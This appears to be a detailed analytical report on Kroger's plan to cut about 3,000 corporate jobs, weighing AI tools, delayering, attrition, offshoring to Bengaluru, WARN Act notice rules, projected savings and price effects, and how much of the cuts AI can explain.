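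| Workflow and HR tools | Corporate employees | Paperwork, routine checks and approvals |

The tools with the most public detail, in the middle of the table, affect head-office work the least. Those in the last row could affect it the most, but there is hardly any description of them. Forecasting and personalised savings clearly affect office jobs, but Kroger has used versions of both for years, so their effect on staffing now depends on how much they have recently improved.

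### Do the tools match the cuts?

Nobody outside Kroger can yet match individual tools to specific jobs. Silverstein reported on 25 November that the first layoff notices had gone to an unspecified number of workers, and Foran's memo did not identify the roles. Outsiders can still check whether the timing and scale are plausible.

The first layoffs came eight months after Kennerley's remark about early stages and two months after a strategy in which the store agents were still under construction. Kroger could use Sage, its forecasting models and any office software it had bought, but it probably didn't have many agents that could run whole office processes. The first cuts therefore more likely depend on merging teams and having fewer managers, or on stopping some work, than on such agents. Kroger is also moving some office work to India, which doesn't require AI either.

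Later cuts could depend much more on AI. Sage went from first workshops to handling 30 kinds of task in five months. If Kroger can build agents for office processes as quickly, it could have dozens in use by 2029. But Sage's progress is only a rough guide, because some office work is harder to automate. A question about a pay stub has one right answer in one database, while deciding which supplier's crackers to stop selling requires data from several departments and a negotiation.

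If the head office has to do the same amount of work with 5,200 people as it did with 8,200, each remaining employee has to do 58% more. AI alone would have to save each of them far more than an hour or two a week to make that possible.

Saving hours also doesn't automatically let Kroger cut jobs. Suppose an agent takes over a report that used to take an analyst ten hours of a 40-hour week. If Kroger has four such analysts who can cover for each other, it can cut one of the four roles. Cutting a role is harder if they work in four departments and know different products, because each analyst has only some spare time. Merging teams makes it easier to use those hours to cut roles, so the reorganisation and the AI may save more together than they would separately.

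Usage figures such as Sage's don't show how large a part AI played in the job cuts. Measuring that would require a record of hours per task before and after a tool was introduced, or at least a count of the roles Kroger removed because of it. Kroger has forecast the financial effect of other projects. In March, it said it expected its e-commerce review to improve the operating profit of its online business by $400 million in 2026, according to Digital Commerce 360, which also reported that Kroger was cutting costs by filling more orders from stores and using outside delivery companies. The same article says Kroger is "investing aggressively" in technology and AI but gives no estimate of what the company expects to save.

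## How the jobs are being removed

Kroger can shrink its head office without AI by removing levels of management, merging teams, leaving vacancies unfilled and moving work abroad. On 18 June, four months before the memo, Foran told analysts that operating more efficiently meant "fewer organizational layers, smarter ways of working", a capability center and the use of AI, according to the transcript of Kroger's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). A capability center is an office that a company owns in a lower-wage country to do technology and support work for the whole company.

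### Fewer layers of management

Removing levels of management is known as delayering. It saves jobs because each remaining manager supervises more people.

Suppose 4,096 office workers report to managers in groups of four. They need 1,024 managers, who need 256 managers above them, then 64, 16, 4 and one chief executive. That makes 1,365 managers in six layers. If each manager supervises eight people instead, the same workers need only 585 managers in four layers of 512, 64, 8 and 1. The change removes 780 jobs, 14% of the total, and a request that goes all the way up passes through two fewer people.

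The same percentage at Kroger would be about 1,170 jobs, well under half of the 3,000. Four people per manager is also a low starting number, and a company whose managers already supervise seven or eight would cut a much smaller share of its jobs. Removing layers of management therefore probably can't produce a cut of this size on its own. Managers also do more than supervise. If a manager who settled disputes with a supplier leaves, someone else has to do it while supervising twice as many people.

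Foran's remarks give some idea of Kroger's layers of management. In June he said he deals with weak stores by spending time with the president of each regional division, the vice presidents under them and the district managers. Kroger also has a senior vice president in charge of the divisions, a job it gave to Victor Smith last winter, according to the transcript of Kroger's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). If each of these people reports to the next, there are at least four levels between Foran and a store manager. It is unclear which levels Foran wants to remove, or whether Kroger counts district managers as corporate employees.

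### Merged teams and abandoned work

Kroger's clearest merger of teams will put all of its data and AI staff under Mahadevan. Teams in the regional divisions are also likely candidates for mergers. If each division has its own staff for hiring, accounts and pricing, one central team could probably do the same work with fewer people. Centralizing works best for tasks that hardly differ between regions, such as paying invoices. It works less well for choosing products, because someone in Arizona may know things about local shoppers that a buyer in Cincinnati doesn't.

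Kroger can also stop doing some work altogether. In March Sargent described the sale of Vitacost, an online seller of vitamins and health foods, and the planned closure of nearly 50 Little Clinic sites as part of simplifying the business. These businesses need some accounting, legal and technical support from head office, but they are small by Kroger's standards, so the office jobs involved are probably few. Kroger expected the Vitacost sale to reduce its 2026 sales by about $300 million, less than 1% of what it sells in a single quarter.

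Other parts of Foran's plan create office work. Kroger is renegotiating agreements with suppliers and buying directly from producers where it used to go through intermediaries, so it needs people to find the producers and check the goods. It also planned to open 30% more new stores in 2026 than in 2025 and to expand into two new regions, which requires people to lease the sites. If Kroger spares some departments because it needs them for this work, it will have to cut the others by more than 37%. For example, if it left a quarter of its corporate jobs alone, it would have to cut almost half of the rest.

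### Attrition

A company can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. If 10% of Kroger's corporate employees left each year (an assumed rate) and Kroger filled none of the vacancies, the staff of 8,200 would lose 820 people in the first year, 738 in the second and 664 in the third. That would remove about 2,200 jobs, and Kroger would have to cut only about 800 more to reach 3,000.

The result depends heavily on the rate:

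| Share of staff who leave each year | Jobs that go in three years | Jobs still to cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,170 | 1,830 |
| 10% | 2,220 | 780 |
| 14% | 2,980 | 20 |

If a little over 14% of employees left each year, Kroger would need no layoffs. In practice, it would have to fill some of the vacancies. If 10% left each year and Kroger replaced half of them, the result would be the same as in the 5% row.

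Attrition is kinder than layoffs, but it gives the company little control over who leaves. The people who can most easily find new jobs tend to leave first, and an announcement like Foran's gives them a reason to start looking. Attrition is also slow. At 10% a year, fewer than 100 people would have left in the six weeks between the memo and Kroger's confirmation of the first layoff notices. Kroger evidently did not want to rely on attrition alone.

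Attrition can also make it harder to see that jobs are moving abroad. If a financial analyst in Cincinnati resigns and Kroger hires the replacement in India, a US job disappears without a layoff.

### The capability center in Bengaluru

Kroger announced its capability center on 5 March 2026, seven months before the memo. Kennerley, the finance chief, told analysts that work on it had started and that he expected "modest benefits in 2026" and more significant ones in 2027 and 2028. He did not mention India, the number of jobs or the name of the person in charge.

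Foran also brought up the center on that call, when an analyst asked how Kroger could protect its profit margins while lowering prices. He listed it among the company's opportunities, along with cheaper goods and less shrink. That suggests he saw it largely as a way to save money, although Kennerley had said its purpose was to speed up decisions and raise productivity.

In June Foran said Kroger might save money by looking at "whether we've got the right number of people sitting in the right locations". The memo's phrase about where work is best done probably refers at least partly to the office in India, because Kroger was already setting it up when Foran wrote the memo.

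The best public evidence about the center's work comes from job advertisements. Sunil (2026), in *Kroger to lay off 3,000 US corporate workers*, found nearly 30 Kroger job titles on the recruitment site Talent500, all of them in Bengaluru, the southern Indian city also known as Bangalore. They include:

- senior audit analyst
- lead financial analyst
- supply chain analyst
- logistics operations specialist
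- senior real estate portfolio specialist

These are ordinary head-office jobs, and Kroger needs people to do them whether or not it uses AI. One is in real estate. Kroger is opening more stores, but some of the extra property work may go to Bengaluru, so the expansion may not protect the property staff in Cincinnati.

Sunil writes that the center is hiring dozens of workers. If each of the 30 job titles covers two or three people, that would be 60 to 90 jobs, or 2–3% of the 3,000 Kroger plans to cut. The center would have to grow much larger to account for most of the cuts. Kennerley's forecast of larger benefits in 2027 and 2028 suggests that it will grow, but not by how much. The advertisements also don't prove that any particular job has moved, since Kroger could be hiring an auditor in Bengaluru without replacing one in Cincinnati.

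The Bengaluru center makes the 3,000 figure harder to interpret. In November, a Kroger spokesperson called the plan a "corporate headcount reduction", which is consistent with 3,000 being a net figure. If Kroger counts its Bengaluru staff as corporate employees, hiring 500 people there would mean cutting 3,500 jobs elsewhere to end up with 5,200. If it doesn't count them, it would cut 3,000.

Other grocers have made the same move. Giant Eagle, a Pittsburgh-area supermarket chain, has a capability center in Bengaluru that supports its stores with data and analytics. Albertsons set one up in 2025, after its merger with Kroger failed, and hired a former manager from the shopping platform Rakuten to run it, according to Grocery Dive.

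Brittain Ladd, a retail expert and former Kroger consultant, defended the cuts in a LinkedIn post that Sunil quotes. He argued that Kroger had put off decisions on outsourcing and technology "that many of its competitors made a decade ago". Albertsons doesn't fit that description, since its center is only a year older than Kroger's. Ladd may have been thinking of larger rivals such as Walmart. If he is right, Kroger is now making some cuts that other retailers made before generative AI existed.

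### Handoffs across time zones

Foran complained in his memo that Kroger had too many handoffs. In *Kroger Is Spending $5 Billion to Cut Prices*, published on the investor site 24/7 Wall St., Ehsan (2026) warns that offshore work at an office in India could add more just as Kroger is rebuilding its pricing.

The time difference makes this worse. When it is 9 a.m. in Cincinnati in winter, it is 7.30 p.m. in Bengaluru, so ordinary working days in the two cities don't overlap. Suppose an analyst in Bengaluru finds two different rents on file for the same store and asks the property manager in Cincinnati which is right. The answer arrives the next day, and each follow-up question adds another day, so three questions that would take ten minutes in the same building can take three days. Kroger could ask some staff to work early or late, but that would make the jobs less attractive.

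How much this matters depends on how Kroger divides the work. Kroger has added a handoff if the team in Bengaluru only collects figures and someone in Cincinnati still makes every decision, but there may be fewer handoffs than before if the team can check a lease, correct the records and approve the payment itself. Work that needs no discussion can also go faster across time zones, since an auditor in Bengaluru can check a day's invoices while it is night in Cincinnati. Titles such as "lead" and "senior" are weak evidence that Kroger wants to give the team some responsibility, because companies use such titles freely.

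Ehsan includes no response from Kroger to the objection. The closest is Kennerley's earlier statement that the center would "streamline decision-making", but he didn't explain how. Foran's aims may conflict, because paying lower wages is a reason to move as many tasks as possible, but reducing handoffs is a reason to move only those that a team can finish by itself.

Much of the public criticism was about the loss of American jobs. *Kroger faces backlash over plan to cut 3,000 US corporate jobs* (Miller, 2026) reported strong reactions on social media to Kroger recruiting in India while cutting jobs at home. Sunil cites a 2016 Pew Research poll in which 80% of Americans said that moving jobs abroad hurts US workers, while 50% said that automation does. The poll is ten years old and did not cover whether people would shop elsewhere as a result, but it suggests one reason a company might prefer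 to talk about technology when it explains job cuts.

### The first layoff notices

On Tuesday 24 November, a Kroger spokesperson confirmed that the company had sent layoff notices to some corporate employees, Silverstein reported. The spokesperson said the notices were part of the plan Kroger announced in October, and again said the company would carry it out by simplifying operations and making better use of technology. The statement did not include the number of employees affected, their locations or severance terms.

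The timing of the notices matches the memo, but the pace of the cuts is hard to judge without knowing how many jobs the notices cover. A first batch of 50 would suggest Kroger is relying mostly on attrition for now, while 1,000 would be a third of the planned cuts.

US federal law doesn't require employers to pay severance, so what laid-off employees receive depends mainly on Kroger's policy and any contracts they have. The amount can matter a lot to someone who has worked there for 20 years and has skills few other employers in the city need, such as knowledge of how Kroger plans its promotions.

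Kroger's 2025 job cuts allow a rough estimate of how many of the 3,000 jobs are in Cincinnati. The city lost about 200 of the nearly 1,000 jobs cut in August 2025, or a fifth. It lost about 600 of the 1,400 cut in all three rounds that year, or 43%, because the two smaller rounds took place entirely in Cincinnati. If its share of the new cuts is between a fifth and 43%, the city will lose about 600 to 1,300 Kroger office jobs by late 2029. The number of layoffs would be lower because of attrition.

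Spreading the cuts over three years means fewer people with similar experience look for work in the same city at the same time. But it also leaves all 8,200 corporate staff wondering for up to three years whether their jobs are safe, including the roughly 5,200 whose jobs Kroger intends to keep.

### When the law requires notice

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 generally requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice of a large layoff to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. Ohio's own version, in effect since September 2025, largely follows the federal act but requires more detail in the notice.

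Under the federal act, an employer must give notice if, within 30 days, it does any of the following at a single site:

- lays off 500 or more full-time workers
- lays off 50 to 499 full-time workers who make up at least a third of those at the site
- closes the site, or a whole operating unit within it, and 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs

Resignations and retirements don't count. Separate buildings can count as one site if they are close together and share staff and a purpose, which could matter in Cincinnati, where Kroger has several offices.

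Under the act, if several smaller layoffs at the same site add up to the threshold within 90 days, the employer owes notice for all of them unless it can show that they had separate causes. At an office with 900 full-time workers, the threshold is a third of them, or 300. If the company lays off 200 people there in mid-January and 150 in mid-March, it has to give notice because the total is 350. It wouldn't have to if the second layoff came in June, more than 90 days after the first.

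At an even pace, Kroger would cut about 250 jobs every three months. Even if all of these were layoffs at one site with more than 750 full-time workers, they would affect less than a third of its staff. Kroger would still have to give notice if it closed a whole unit of 50 people or more. But it could lawfully carry out much of the plan without filing anything with the state, particularly if it cut a few people from each of many teams. A lack of filings would therefore be weak evidence that few people had lost their jobs. The three-year schedule doesn't show that Kroger meant to avoid the law, since it also needs time to merge teams and set up the office in India.

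The notices that Silverstein reported may be ordinary letters of dismissal, for which federal law sets no fixed notice period. If the WARN Act applies, and Kroger sent the notices on the day it confirmed them, the jobs can't end before 23 January 2027 unless the act makes an exception. An employer that violates the act can owe each worker up to 60 days of pay and benefits.

### Another head office

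Kroger's pending purchase of Giant Eagle would add a second head office while Kroger is trying to shrink its own. Giant Eagle has its own departments for work such as finance, hiring and buying, and Kroger would not need both sets for long. At first, however, Kroger might need more office workers to move Giant Eagle's payroll, supplier contracts and product data into its systems. Kroger could also combine the two companies' centers in Bengaluru, which would give it experienced grocery staff there sooner than hiring them individually.

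Buying Giant Eagle would also make it harder to check whether Kroger has kept to its plan. If Kroger cut 3,000 of its present corporate jobs and took on 1,000 people from Giant Eagle's offices, its corporate workforce would fall by only 2,000, to about 6,200. If it later cut 500 of the added jobs, it could count them towards the 3,000 or report them separately as savings from the purchase.

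## Where the savings go and what they can do to prices

Kroger says it is cutting corporate jobs partly to lower prices, but the cuts would save too little to lower prices by much. On the assumptions below, they would save about $350 million a year, or 24 cents on a $100 purchase. Most of the money for lower prices would have to come from paying less for goods and running fewer promotions.

### The plan through 2029

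At its Investor Update on 20 October, Kroger (2026) presented a plan to build "America's Favorite Grocer". According to Ehsan, Kroger aims for about $4 billion in annualized cost savings by 2029, half of it from the cost of goods, and will invest $5 billion in "customer value" through 2029. The $5 billion covers simpler promotions, better merchandising, updated store formats and larger loyalty programmes as well as lower everyday prices, so only part of it will reach shoppers as lower prices.

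The $4 billion is a yearly rate. If a change in December 2029 saves Kroger $10 million a month, the company can count it as $120 million. The $5 billion is almost certainly a total for the whole period, since both Ehsan and Inklebarger describe it as an investment "through 2029". Spending $5 billion every year would take more than Kroger's adjusted operating profit for 2025, which was $4.9 billion according to Quartr's *The Kroger Co (KR) Proxy filing summary* (2026). It would also exceed the planned savings, which would be hard to reconcile with the description of the investment as "entirely self-funded" by Kennerley, the finance chief.

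His claim is arithmetically possible. If savings rise evenly from nothing at the start of 2027 to an annual rate of $4 billion at the end of 2029, Kroger saves about $6 billion over the three years. But a price cut made in 2027 also costs money in 2028 and 2029. If the yearly cost of the investment rises in equal steps and totals $5 billion, Kroger spends $0.8 billion in the first year, $1.7 billion in the second and $2.5 billion in the third. The third-year spending is 1.7% of Kroger's 2025 sales of $147.6 billion. Even if all of it went into price cuts, groceries that now cost $100 would still cost $98.30.

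Savings on this scale don't necessarily lower Kroger's operating costs, because they are presumably measured against what it would otherwise have spent. Suppose those costs are a fifth of sales, or about $30 billion, and rising wages and rents increase them by 3% a year. After three years they would be almost $3 billion higher. The $2 billion that Kroger hopes to save outside the cost of goods wouldn't cover that increase, so it would also need sales growth to cover the rest.

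Kroger has connected the job cuts to prices only in general terms. Silverstein quotes a spokesperson who said in November that the cuts were meant "to lower prices and improve the shopping experience". Kennerley told investors that the $5 billion would come partly from cost-cutting and partly from relying less on promotions. But Ehsan points out that Kroger did not say the savings from the job cuts would pay for it. A company doesn't keep the wages it saves in a separate account, so outsiders will struggle to check whether that money went into lower prices.

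Using fewer promotions to pay for lower everyday prices also means some shoppers will pay more. Suppose a jar of sauce normally costs $5 and Kroger sells half its jars at a promotional price of $4, for an average of $4.50. If it drops the promotion and charges $4.40 every day, the shelf price falls by 60 cents, but the average price paid falls by only 10 cents. People who used to wait for the promotion pay 40 cents more. It is unclear whether the $5 billion is based on the 60-cent cut in the shelf price or the 10-cent drop in the average price paid.

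Inklebarger lists three financial targets:

- growth of about 3% in comparable sales in 2029, without fuel and pharmacy
- growth of 3–6% a year in adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, taxes and the accounting charges for ageing assets
- growth of 7–11% a year in adjusted earnings per share

The two profit targets cover the financial years 2027 to 2029. All three leave out Giant Eagle, whose 197 stores Kroger is buying for $1.65 billion and expects to own in 2027.

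Earnings per share can grow faster than profit if a company buys back its own shares. If profit rises 5% and the number of shares falls 3%, earnings per share rise about 8%. Kroger therefore doesn't need 7% profit growth to meet the third target, but it does need some. Its promises of faster earnings growth for shareholders and lower prices for customers depend on the same savings, and Ehsan sees a tension between them.

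The sales target isn't directly comparable with Kroger's recent quarterly figures, which exclude fuel but include pharmacy. Medicare's lower drug prices have held those figures down in 2026 but won't affect the new measure. Kroger changed its financial framework on 20 October to give investors a clearer view of its core grocery business, according to dpa-AFX's *Kroger Announces Updated Financial Framework, Reaffirms FY26 Outlook* (2026). That aim is reasonable, but a rise from almost zero growth to 3% would come partly from the change of measure.

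### What the job cuts could save

The yearly saving can be estimated with a simple formula:

net saving = jobs cut × cost per job − cost of replacement staff abroad − yearly AI spending

The cost of a job includes salary, benefits, payroll taxes, software and office space. This estimate assumes $150,000 per job, a figure that does not come from Kroger. Head offices employ both payroll clerks and senior software engineers, so the true average could be well above or below that.

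If each job costs Kroger $150,000 a year, cutting 3,000 would save $450 million a year. That is about 11% of the $4 billion in planned savings and 0.3% of Kroger's 2025 sales, or 30 cents on a $100 grocery bill.

Kroger is hiring office staff in Bengaluru. If it replaces a third of the 3,000 jobs with jobs there that cost $50,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year on them. If it also spends $50 million a year on AI to do some of the remaining work, the net saving would fall to $350 million a year, or 24 cents on a $100 purchase.

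| Assumptions | Yearly saving | Share of the $4 billion | Saving on a $100 shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 per job, no deductions | $450 million | 11% | 30 cents |
| $150,000 per job, with both deductions | $350 million | 9% | 24 cents |
| $100,000 per job, with both deductions | $200 million | 5% | 14 cents |
| $200,000 per job, with both deductions | $500 million | 13% | 34 cents |

The figure for AI spending is the weakest of these assumptions. In March Grocery Dive reported that Kroger planned to spend on technology, AI and supply chain modernization this year, but gave no amount. The formula should include only AI that replaces office work, not the shopping assistant Kroger was also expanding, which has to pay for itself through higher sales. At $150,000 per job, AI spending would have to reach $400 million a year to cancel out the saving, which seems unlikely for office software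 at a company with 8,200 corporate employees.

These are yearly savings once all the jobs are gone. If Kroger cuts 1,000 jobs a year at an even pace, it saves about $75 million in the first year, $225 million in the second and $375 million in the third, before deductions. The three-year total of $675 million is 13.5% of the $5 billion. Severance would reduce it further. If Kroger laid off 2,000 people and paid them an average of $40,000 each, severance would total $80 million, more than the first year's savings.

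At any plausible cost per job, the cuts would supply only part of the $2 billion in savings that isn't supposed to come from the cost of goods. To supply all of it, each job would have to cost Kroger about $670,000 a year. Even closing the head office entirely would save only $1.2 billion at $150,000 per job, or 83 cents on a $100 shop.

Paying less for goods would save Kroger far more than the job cuts. If goods cost Kroger 77 cents per dollar of sales, it spends about $114 billion a year on them, and the planned $2 billion saving is 1.8% of that. If suppliers cut their prices by 0.4%, Kroger would save as much as it would by cutting all 3,000 jobs. Kroger therefore has a strong reason to be careful about which jobs it cuts. If it lost so many experienced buyers that it paid 0.4% more for goods, the extra cost would cancel out the savings from the job cuts.

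### Cents off a basket

Stan reports an analyst's view that the savings may take only cents off a basket, which is consistent with the estimates above. Savings of $350 million a year work out at 12 cents on a $50 shop. If the same groceries cost $100 at Kroger and $95 at Walmart, a saving of 24 cents would close about a twentieth of the gap.

Shoppers might notice the savings more if Kroger spent the $350 million on products that make up 5% of its sales, such as milk, eggs and bananas. It could lower their prices by almost 5%, so a $4 carton of milk would cost about $3.80. Shoppers remember the prices of things they buy every week, so this might improve Kroger's reputation more than cutting the price of everything by a quarter of a cent per dollar.

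Traditional grocers use a few bargains to bring in customers who then do a full shop, but this may not work as well as it used to. In Marketplace's *Kroger’s quarterly earnings were flat. Are shoppers trading down?* (2026), the consultant Bobby Gibbs says people love a deal but also notice what they pay for the whole basket. Online ordering and delivery make it easier to split a shop among several stores, so a customer can buy the cheap milk from Kroger and everything else from Aldi.

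Marketplace describes Kroger as stuck in the middle while shoppers choose either cheap groceries or an occasional expensive treat. Miguel Gomez, a professor of food marketing at Cornell University, says people stay loyal to particular brands of drinks, baby formula and dog food but care less about the brand of cereal, frozen food and canned goods. Kroger can keep some of those customers with its own brands, which Inklebarger says are a $40 billion business. But a customer who swaps a $5 box of cereal for a $3 store-brand box reduces Kroger's sales by $2.

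Foran said the plan "is not about being the cheapest", which is sensible, since Walmart and Aldi could probably afford to lower their prices too. Walmart announced price cuts in August 2026, Marketplace reported. If rivals respond to every reduction, Kroger may not gain market share, though its customers would still benefit.

### The price pilot

The best evidence for Foran's strategy comes from stores that already use the new pricing. Mary Ellen Adcock, Kroger's chief merchant, said at the Investor Update that sales at stores with a full year of the new pricing grew about 2.3 percentage points faster than at the rest of the chain. Kroger plans to have the new prices in about 250 stores by the end of 2026 and to add roughly 450 in 2027, which would bring the total to about a quarter of its 2,700 stores.

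Kroger began the price test under Sargent, because a store with a full year of results in October 2026 must have started by October 2025, four months before Foran took over. Foran is now expanding the test. Since it began before he announced the 3,000 job cuts, Kroger didn't need those savings to start lowering prices, though it may need them to lower prices everywhere.

If the effect holds, a 2.3-point gain in 700 stores of average size would add about 0.6 points to the whole chain's growth, which is a lot for a company whose identical sales have hardly grown. The gain might not repeat, because a store that attracts new customers in its first year of lower prices has to attract still more in the second to keep growing at the same rate.

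Whether the new prices caused the difference depends partly on how Kroger chose the stores, which Ehsan's account does not cover. Kroger may have picked stores with good managers or in growing suburbs, which would have beaten the rest anyway. Or it may have picked stores that had just had a bad year, some of which would have recovered without help. Refurbishing the stores or adding staff at the same time would also have raised sales.

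The number of stores in the pilot also matters. Suppose growth at individual stores typically differs from the average by 5 percentage points. With 25 stores, chance alone would typically shift the pilot's average by about 1 point, so a 2.3-point gap would be fairly convincing. With only five stores, chance could easily produce a gap that large.

Customers may also have switched from one Kroger store to another. If a family drives past its usual Kroger to reach one with lower prices, sales rise at the pilot store and fall at the other, which widens the gap between them without any gain for Kroger. Kroger should be able to check this, because customers use a loyalty card for about 95% of its sales. With 450 more stores due in 2027, it could also match pairs of similar stores and choose at random which one in each pair gets the new prices.

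Even if the new prices did raise sales by 2.3%, they may have reduced profit. Suppose a store sells goods for $100 that cost it $77, leaving $23 for wages, rent and profit. It lowers its prices by 1% and its sales rise to $102.30. At the lower prices, it has to sell 3.3% more items to reach that figure, which raises the total cost of its goods to $79.57. It now has $22.73 left, 27 cents less than before, and its staff have more items to shelve.

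In this example, the store makes more profit only if it lowers prices by less than about 0.7%. Knowing the size of Kroger's price cuts would therefore be as useful as knowing its sales growth. The example also shows why Foran needs savings elsewhere. The profit from extra customers can cover part of a price cut, but probably not all of it at a grocer with such thin margins.

### How investors reacted

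Kroger's share price moved little in response to the memo or the plan. The shares fell 1.6% to $61.66 on the morning of 13 October, the day after the memo (Ott, 2026, *Kroger to lay off 3K corporate employees*). On 20 October they rose as much as 2.6% during the Investor Update session but closed down 0.11% at $62.98. They gained 1.83% the next day to close at $64.13, which valued the company at $37.87 billion.

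Investors would have had good reason to push Kroger's share price up if they had expected the company to keep the savings. After tax at an assumed 25%, $350 million a year is about 44 cents for each of its roughly 590 million shares. Investors were paying about 12 times yearly earnings, so the savings could have been worth over $5 a share. The shares fell slightly on 13 October, which could mean that investors expected the money to go into lower prices or that they had already expected job cuts. But shares often move by 1–2% in a day for no clear reason, so the drop is weak evidence for either explanation.

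### The third-quarter results

On 3 December Kroger reported that its savings were ahead of plan while its sales had almost stopped growing. Identical sales without fuel rose 0.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kroger Q3 2026* (2026), but adjusted earnings per share rose 17% to $1.23. Foran said the cost savings were fully funding Kroger's investments in customer value and employees' wages.

Kroger raised its forecast for adjusted earnings per share this year from $5.10–5.30 to $5.20–5.35. This was mostly because of LIFO ("last in, first out"), an accounting method that treats the goods a company bought most recently as the first it sells. Under LIFO, profit improves when the cost of new stock rises less than expected, even if the company's operations don't change. Kroger expects operating profit excluding this effect to finish towards the low end of its forecast range.

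Kroger expects the same of identical sales, which it forecast in September would grow 0.2–0.8%. Because sales grew 1.0% in the first quarter, finishing the year at 0.2% would mean a fall of nearly 1% in the fourth quarter. The shares slipped in early trading after the results.

The 3,000 job cuts can't explain the savings in these results. The quarter ended on 7 November (Kroger, 2026), 26 days after Foran's memo and more than two weeks before the company confirmed the first layoff notices. Some people will have left in those 26 days without being replaced. If 10% of corporate employees leave each year, about 58 would have left in that time, and Kroger would have saved around $300,000 on their pay by 7 November.

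Other changes fit the timing of the gross margin improvement better. 24/7 Wall St. attributes it to cheaper sourcing, a different mix of pharmacy sales and a more profitable online business. The online business alone could account for a lot, since Kroger was targeting a $400 million improvement in its online operating profit for 2026, more than the 3,000 job cuts are likely to save in a year.

Earlier office cuts may also have helped. If each job cost Kroger $150,000 a year, cutting nearly 1,000 of them in August 2025 would save about $150 million a year. But those cuts came early in the third quarter of 2025, so they explain little of the improvement since then.

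Kroger also expects to spend $2 billion on share buybacks by the end of the 2027 financial year, which its board approved with the December results. That is more than five times the estimated yearly saving from the job cuts. Kroger can buy back shares and lower prices at the same time, but the buybacks leave less money for price cuts.

The job cuts will take a while to visibly affect profit. If 500 of the jobs are gone by February 2027, Kroger will save about $23 million in its next 16-week first quarter, which it is due to report in June.

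## How much of the job loss AI explains

AI probably explains little of Kroger's first layoffs, though it could explain a good deal of the full 3,000 by 2029. Here, AI "explains" a job cut if Kroger would have kept the job had the technology not existed. That would include an analyst laid off because an AI agent now writes their weekly reports, but not one laid off because two departments merged, even if both lost their jobs on the same day.

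### Three explanations

In *Kroger To Cut 37% Of Corporate Jobs*, on the investor site 24/7 Wall St., McIntyre (2026) called the plan "Another AI Win" and wrote that Kroger directly cited AI as the reason. On this view, the company no longer needs these employees because AI already does their work or will within months. McIntyre goes further than the published parts of Foran's memo, which mention only "technology".

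Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026 that companies are cutting jobs now because they expect AI to do the work later. About 60% of the roughly 1,000 executives they surveyed said their organisation had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, while only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use. Executives may not know exactly why their company cut jobs, but they have little reason to understate the effect of their own AI.

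Sceptics think many of these cuts are ordinary cost-cutting, with AI as a convenient reason, and call the practice "AI washing". Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, says the labour data do not show AI replacing workers en masse, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The same article suggests that a plan looks a lot like plain cost-cutting if the company can't say which work it will redesign.

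The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| | AI already does the work | Kroger expects AI to do it later | Ordinary cost-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Cuts follow the launch of office tools | Cuts come before the tools, or over several years | Cuts follow weak sales, a failed deal or a new chief executive |
| Roles cut | Those whose tasks the tools cover | A broad target first, details later | Managers, duplicate teams, dropped projects |
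| Offshore hiring | Little, because nobody needs to do the work | Some, to fill the gap until the tools are ready | A lot, in the same kinds of job |
| Output | The same work with fewer people | Backlogs and rehiring if the tools are late | Less work, or the same work at lower wages |

All three could be true of different jobs within one plan.

### Testing them on Kroger

The pace of Kroger's job cuts can be explained without AI. The company cut about 1,400 office jobs in 2025 without mentioning AI, and at that pace it would cut 4,200 in three years, well above the 3,000 it now plans.

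That comparison probably overstates how much of the job loss cost-cutting explains. Part of the 2025 total was a backlog of cuts from the Albertsons merger bid, and companies usually cut the easiest jobs first. Kroger has already lost 1,400 people and may find it much harder to do without another 3,000. Foran may have promised that many cuts only because he expects better software.

The timing also fits Foran's arrival and the slump in sales. But *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers because of automation. A company may own the technology for years and use it to cut jobs only when money gets tight. Weak sales therefore fit all three explanations and are poor evidence for choosing between them.

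The timing of events in 2026 is better evidence about AI's role. Kroger sent the first layoff notices only eight months after its finance chief said its AI work was at an early stage, which is probably too soon for AI to have taken over much office work.

Foran also announced the number before Kroger told anyone which roles would go. If Kroger had found 3,000 jobs' worth of automated work, it would presumably have a list of roles to cut. Foran may have one and be keeping it private, which would be normal. Otherwise, 3,000 is a target, and managers will have to find the jobs to meet it. Setting a target would be consistent with either cost-cutting or a bet on future AI.

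Kroger's recruitment in Bengaluru is the best evidence that AI isn't already doing the work. The company wouldn't need a senior audit analyst there if software could do the auditing. But the evidence covers only dozens of jobs, and one auditor in Bengaluru who uses AI might replace two in Cincinnati. In that case, lower wages and AI would both have contributed to the job losses, and no one could separate their effects precisely.

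The most informative test would be to compare an office's output before and after the cuts, but Kroger has not published the figures needed, such as how many supplier invoices an office pays in a month, how many it gets wrong and how many people it takes. For example, 50 people might pay 100,000 invoices a month. If 30 people later pay the same number with no more errors and no help from contractors or staff in India, software has very likely replaced some of the work. If the 30 pay only 70,000 and suppliers start to complain, Kroger has simply cut staff.

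Ordinary cost-cutting best explains the evidence so far. Kroger's expectations for future AI are the more plausible reason for the size of the target, but this inference relies mostly on Foran's wording and the depth of the cut.

### Counting AI-attributed layoffs

Two counts of AI-attributed layoffs appear often in the news, and both rely on what employers say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026. They included layoffs only if the company announced them and named AI as the reason. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, objects that the bank has not shown how it calculated the total.

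The other count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly report on announced cuts. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of that month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the number of cuts attributed to AI to 142,393 for the year and 214,218 since 2023. Without November, Challenger's total since 2023 is about 193,000, 7% below Goldman's for nearly the same period. The similar totals suggest the arithmetic is sound, but they don't confirm that AI caused the cuts, because both counts start from the same kind of announcement.

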